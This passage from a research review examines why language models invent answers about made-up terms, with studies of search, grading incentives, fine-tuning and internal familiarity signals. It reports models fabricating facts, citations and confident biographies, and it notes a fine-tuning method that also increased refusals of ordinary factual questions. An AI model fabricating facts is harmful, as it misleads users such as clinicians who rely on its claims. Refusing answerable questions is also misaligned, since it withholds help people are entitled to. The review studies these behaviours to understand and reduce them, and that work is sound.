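A search engine usually finds nothing about a made-up term, which should prompt a model to abstain. Jung and Gonen noticed that the current Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude apps often abstained after searching, but they did not measure the rate. They point out that search may help less in languages with less text online, and that hospitals and security agencies may not allow it.

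Search also makes models less likely to invent sources, but it seems less effective at preventing them from making up what a source says. In the main part of HalluHard, models had to answer difficult questions and cite a source for each claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited sources that failed the check for 38.6% of its claims without search and 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source did not support the claim in 29.5% of cases for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

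Search can make models worse at declining to answer questions that contain a false assumption about real things. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and on similar questions that had answers. With search, the average score on the answerable questions rose from 50.8% to 65.3%, but abstention on the questions with false assumptions fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that fall. Among the other eight, abstention fell by about 4 points on average, and two abstained slightly more often with search.

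The effect of search depends on which documents it finds. When all the relevant documents indicated that a question had no answer, models abstained about 90% of the time or more. When all of them seemed to support an answer, models abstained less than 20% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because an obviously false assumption is more likely to have a page debunking it. There are few pages saying that tigers don't lay eggs, and even fewer saying that entermolecule chemistry doesn't exist.

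### Interpretation or fabrication?

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, became a famous example in April 2025. Users found that they could type a made-up saying followed by "meaning" and get a confident explanation, as Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes. The best-known saying was "You can't lick a badger twice", which Google explained as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time after they have been tricked once. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* calls this a logical attempt to explain a saying that doesn't exist. Orland's *Google search’s made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (2025) partly defends some of the explanations.

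People often interpret new expressions. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* gives the example of "deepfake", which people understood from its parts when it was new. The same 2025 paper generated 10,000 compounds that are not in its list of existing words, including "zoodough", which a reader would naturally take to mean dough used in a zoo. A model that refused to suggest any meaning for "zoodough" would be less helpful than a person.

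PhantomBench has cases like this too, such as the invented term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so the obvious reading is skin inflammation caused by the drug. Suppose three models reply as follows.

| Reply | Counted in PhantomBench as | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| The name suggests skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but I don't know it as an established term. | Abstention | Interpretation |
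| Levamisole dermatitis is skin inflammation caused by levamisole. | Hallucination | Sensible reading, presented as an established term |
| Levamisole dermatitis was first described in 1974 and affects 3% of patients. | Hallucination | Fabrication |

A guess at an expression's meaning is a sensible interpretation if it follows from the expression's parts and the reader can tell that it is a guess. It becomes a fabrication when the reply presents that meaning as already in use, or adds facts that the parts can't supply, such as a date or a discoverer. Google's reading of the badger saying was sensible, but presenting it as the meaning of an existing idiom was a fabrication. The middle reply in the table is a mild case because its only unsupported claim is that the term is established. The last reply could lead a doctor to rely on an invented statistic, but PhantomBench counts the two replies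 equally.

Its detailed results suggest that such readings account for part of the hallucination rate. When asked for the meaning of terms made from disease names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", the six models treated the term as real in 47% of replies on average. The average was 22% for names such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", whose parts reveal much less. When asked for a date, which nobody can read from the parts of a name, the models averaged 21% for the disease terms and 18% for the other names. If familiar parts only made a term look real, the gap should have been similar for both questions. Familiar parts probably do make a term look somewhat more real, because the models also confirmed the existence of the disease terms about twice as often as that of the other names.

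The right reading isn't always obvious, even to people. "Zoodough" could equally mean modelling dough for making animals. *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* (2025) compared definitions of new Greek words by people and AI, and found the least agreement on compounds. People also differed from one another. A confident reading can also hide a mistake in the question. If a comma has dropped out of a patient's record, "hemophilia lymphoma" may be two separate diagnoses, and a model that explains it as a single disease makes the error harder to notice.

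A tester could therefore mark three things separately: whether the suggested meaning follows from the parts, whether the reply presents the term as established, and whether it adds invented facts. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) shows how much results can depend on such distinctions. The study gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented. Of the 500 replies, 449 contained at least one unsupported element, most often a citation that the researchers could not verify, but only 65 contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Across the models, the share of replies with any unsupported element ranged from 73% to 100%, while the share with a serious error ranged only from 10% to 16%.

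Allaf and Ozcan chose the severity levels themselves, and their rule for detecting caution was crude. A long description of an invented treatment counted as a fabricated protocol only if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of cautious ones, so a single such phrase anywhere in the reply could keep the description from being counted. Caution should count only if it applies to the doubtful claim. In HalluLens, a Claude model described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could "confidently provide", but it expressed no doubt that the plant exists.

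## Why models invent answers or decline

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and people rarely bring up a subject in writing only to say they know nothing about it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, it wrote "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone with that name. When it was asked the question as a chatbot, it declined to answer. Training after pretraining had taught it to decline, but such training works much better in some models than in others.

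### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate at which pretrained models invent facts. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a corpus has ten documents, each stating one such fact. One fact appears in four documents, another in three, and three more in one document each.

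If we remove a document at random, its fact will be missing from the other nine only if it appeared once, which is true of three documents in ten. The next new document therefore has roughly a 30% chance of stating a fact that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. It divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of documents. Dividing by the number of different facts would give 60% instead.

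A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text at that rate, on average. If 30% of future statements will be facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to statements missing from that data. The data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

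With a probability of at least 99%, the share of invented statements in what the model writes is at least

*M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *M* is the share of documents whose fact appears once, *F* the number of true facts, *H* the number of possible false ones and *n* the number of documents. For ten documents the last term is about 2.2, so the bound is useless. For a million documents, with *M* at 30% and a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 29% of its statements.

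The proof assumes that the documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The bound sets no minimum for facts that appear several times or follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. It therefore doesn't explain why models invent references to articles, since most real articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

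Experiments support the general relationship better than the exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of each term varies widely with the model and the data. Deliberately miscalibrating a model by moving probability towards facts it had learned well reduced hallucination.

### Birthdays and the option to decline

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer prompts and whose training data includes some "I don't know" replies. They showed that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their argument uses a hypothetical test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and the model counts as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A calibrated model that misclassifies a share *m* of these statements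 will make errors in at least about 2*m* of what it writes. For birthdays missing from the corpus, the model can only guess, so *m* is close to one half and nearly every date it gives will be wrong. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

The older bound is useless for birthdays because it subtracts the term 300*F*/*H*, which is about 0.82 when each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The newer bound replaces that term with 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model learned from 100 million examples, and 20% of them gave a person's birthday that appeared nowhere else in the data, at least 18% of a calibrated model's replies would be wrong.

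Researchers disagree about whether this makes hallucination inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues counter with the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it predicts text poorly. The minimum rate therefore applies to models that remain calibrated, and later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

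### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They argue that developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, and so end up favouring models that guess.

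They propose telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Break-even confidence *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
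|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question.

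| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Same, with check | Same, told the penalty but no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty in the prompt helped about as much as the check did.

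Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer didn't stop them from answering too often when the penalty was high. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They must have either overestimated their chances of being right or not acted on their estimates.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check slightly improved accuracy when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. But that version of the check picked the better of two answers and never declined, so the result isn't evidence that a model can decline without lowering its score under ordinary grading. They acknowledge that users rarely state how much a mistake would matter, so a model could decline appropriately in a test that states the penalty and still guess in everyday use.

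### Changing the rewards and the examples

The incentive argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but not that the reward is why models guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also earned −3, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When declining earned 0, so that guessing had the higher expected reward only above 60% confidence, the model declined more as questions became less familiar. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

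If a model can't learn each example answer to a set of unfamiliar questions, it can still reduce its penalty in training by learning what kind of answer they tend to have. Kang and colleagues tested this by training a model on multiple-choice questions. The unfamiliar questions always had B or C as the answer, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C.

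After the unfamiliar quiz questions in the training data were relabelled with "I don't know", the model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. In a control, the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. That model also declined to answer some questions, but no more often on unfamiliar ones than on familiar ones. Which training questions are labelled "I don't know" therefore matters more than how many are.

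*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of matching fine-tuning data to what a model has already learned. One of them, Recall Rewrite, led the model to refuse substantially more unanswerable questions, including those about invented concepts. It also produced the most refusals on ordinary factual questions, so part of the gain may come from a general reluctance to answer.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on real facts that it had failed to produce in any of 170 attempts (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). The model learned these facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions. When the training data contained only unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known was 95.6% if training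 stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

This is closer to forgetting than to inventing facts about something unfamiliar. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the answers to them become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which may explain some of the errors. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts because they were concerned that invented ones might behave differently, so their result may not apply to fine-tuning on facts about trelks.

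### Signals for known and unknown names

To decline selectively, a model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of them active at once. They took names of players, films, songs and cities, and compared those Gemma 2 could recall facts about with those it got every question wrong about.

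One signal was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown names, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name signals were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals while the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name signal made the model decline almost all of them, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The unknown-name signal seems to work partly by reducing the attention that later parts of the model give to the name, which makes facts about the name harder to retrieve.

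These boosts were about twice as large as the model's normal internal activity at that point. Boosts that large could change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on the signal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines this distinction in an audit of the same two signals. Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence that the model relies on the unknown-name signal, because refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

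*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to Polish and reports that changing such signals can stop a model from declining as easily as it can make one decline. It also warns that a system that declines whenever a name seems unfamiliar will decline more often when asked about obscure but real people and places.

### When a name is partly familiar

Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar signals and appears to decline by default. Signals for "can't answer" are active at the start of any chat, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. When researchers boosted the known-answer signals in the question about Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Boosting the unknown-name signals was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

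A name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer signals. When the researchers strongly suppressed those signals, Claude declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher.

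### A signal that comes too late

A model can also give an answer despite internal signs that the question has none. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models just before they produced the first token of a reply. They took the score of the most likely token that doesn't begin a refusal and subtracted the score of the most likely token that does. A positive difference predicts an answer, and the prediction matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. For one unanswerable question, the difference in Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, so the most likely first token of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most likely first token of a refusal.

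The result was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the result to components that typically make up about 5% of the model. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome.

Strengthening the late components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Reading the components' activity worked better. A small separate program trained on that activity correctly judged whether 81.4% of questions were answerable, compared with 69.2% for the models' own tendency to answer or decline, and it misjudged only 12.7% of the answerable ones.

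I would be cautious about the labels for these components. Removing those labelled as favouring answering made the models answer *more* often. 31.7% of decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The idea that answering comes first also differs from the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps because the models and questions differed. The test questions either had no definite answer or lacked the passage needed to answer them, and none of the three sets was designed around invented terms.

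### Rare facts and invented terms

| Explanation | Rare real fact | Undefined invented term |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains many facts only once | Fits | Doesn't fit, because there is no missing fact |
| Web text rarely shows people declining | Fits | Fits |
| Grading rewards guesses | Fits, because a guess may be right | Fits only as a habit carried over from real questions |
| Fine-tuning sets the usual reply to unfamiliar questions | Fits | Fits |
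| A familiar name suppresses declining | Fits if the name is better known than the fact | Fits if parts of the term are familiar |
| The model has stored the fact but can't recall it | Fits | Can't apply |

Kalai and Vempala treat invented subjects as a separate cause of hallucination. Their example is a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. A model could break off and admit that it has no idea, but few sentences in the training text do this.

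Grading is less able to explain why models answer questions about invented terms, because no guess about them can be correct. But a model may assign some probability to a term being real. For example, it might give "trelk" a 5% chance of being a real animal and, if it is real, give its guess about the animal a 10% chance of being right. If only correct answers earn a point, guessing would earn 0.005 points on average and declining would earn none. A model trained on questions about real things could therefore learn to answer everything.

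Fine-tuning best explains why some models invent answers much more often than others. All the models learn from broadly similar web text, yet their fabrication rates on PhantomBench ranged from 7% to 73%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that, when asked about little-known people, some models often declined while others always wrote a confident biography.

Name recognition could explain why models describe "hemophilia lymphoma" more readily than "Clutterine". The first term combines the names of two real diseases, and recognizing them may keep a model from declining, much as recognizing Karpathy's name did. Ferrando and colleagues tested names of people, films, songs and cities, so this is a guess for technical terms. Measuring the known-name and unknown-name signals on PhantomBench's concepts would test this explanation.

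A model may also fail to answer a question about a rare real fact because it has stored the fact but can't produce it when asked directly, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes. Models can sometimes recognise such an answer among several options, and working through related information first can help them recall it. Extra reasoning can therefore turn a wrong answer about an obscure poet into a correct one. With a made-up concept like a trelk, there is nothing to recall, so reasoning helps only if it leads the model to decline.
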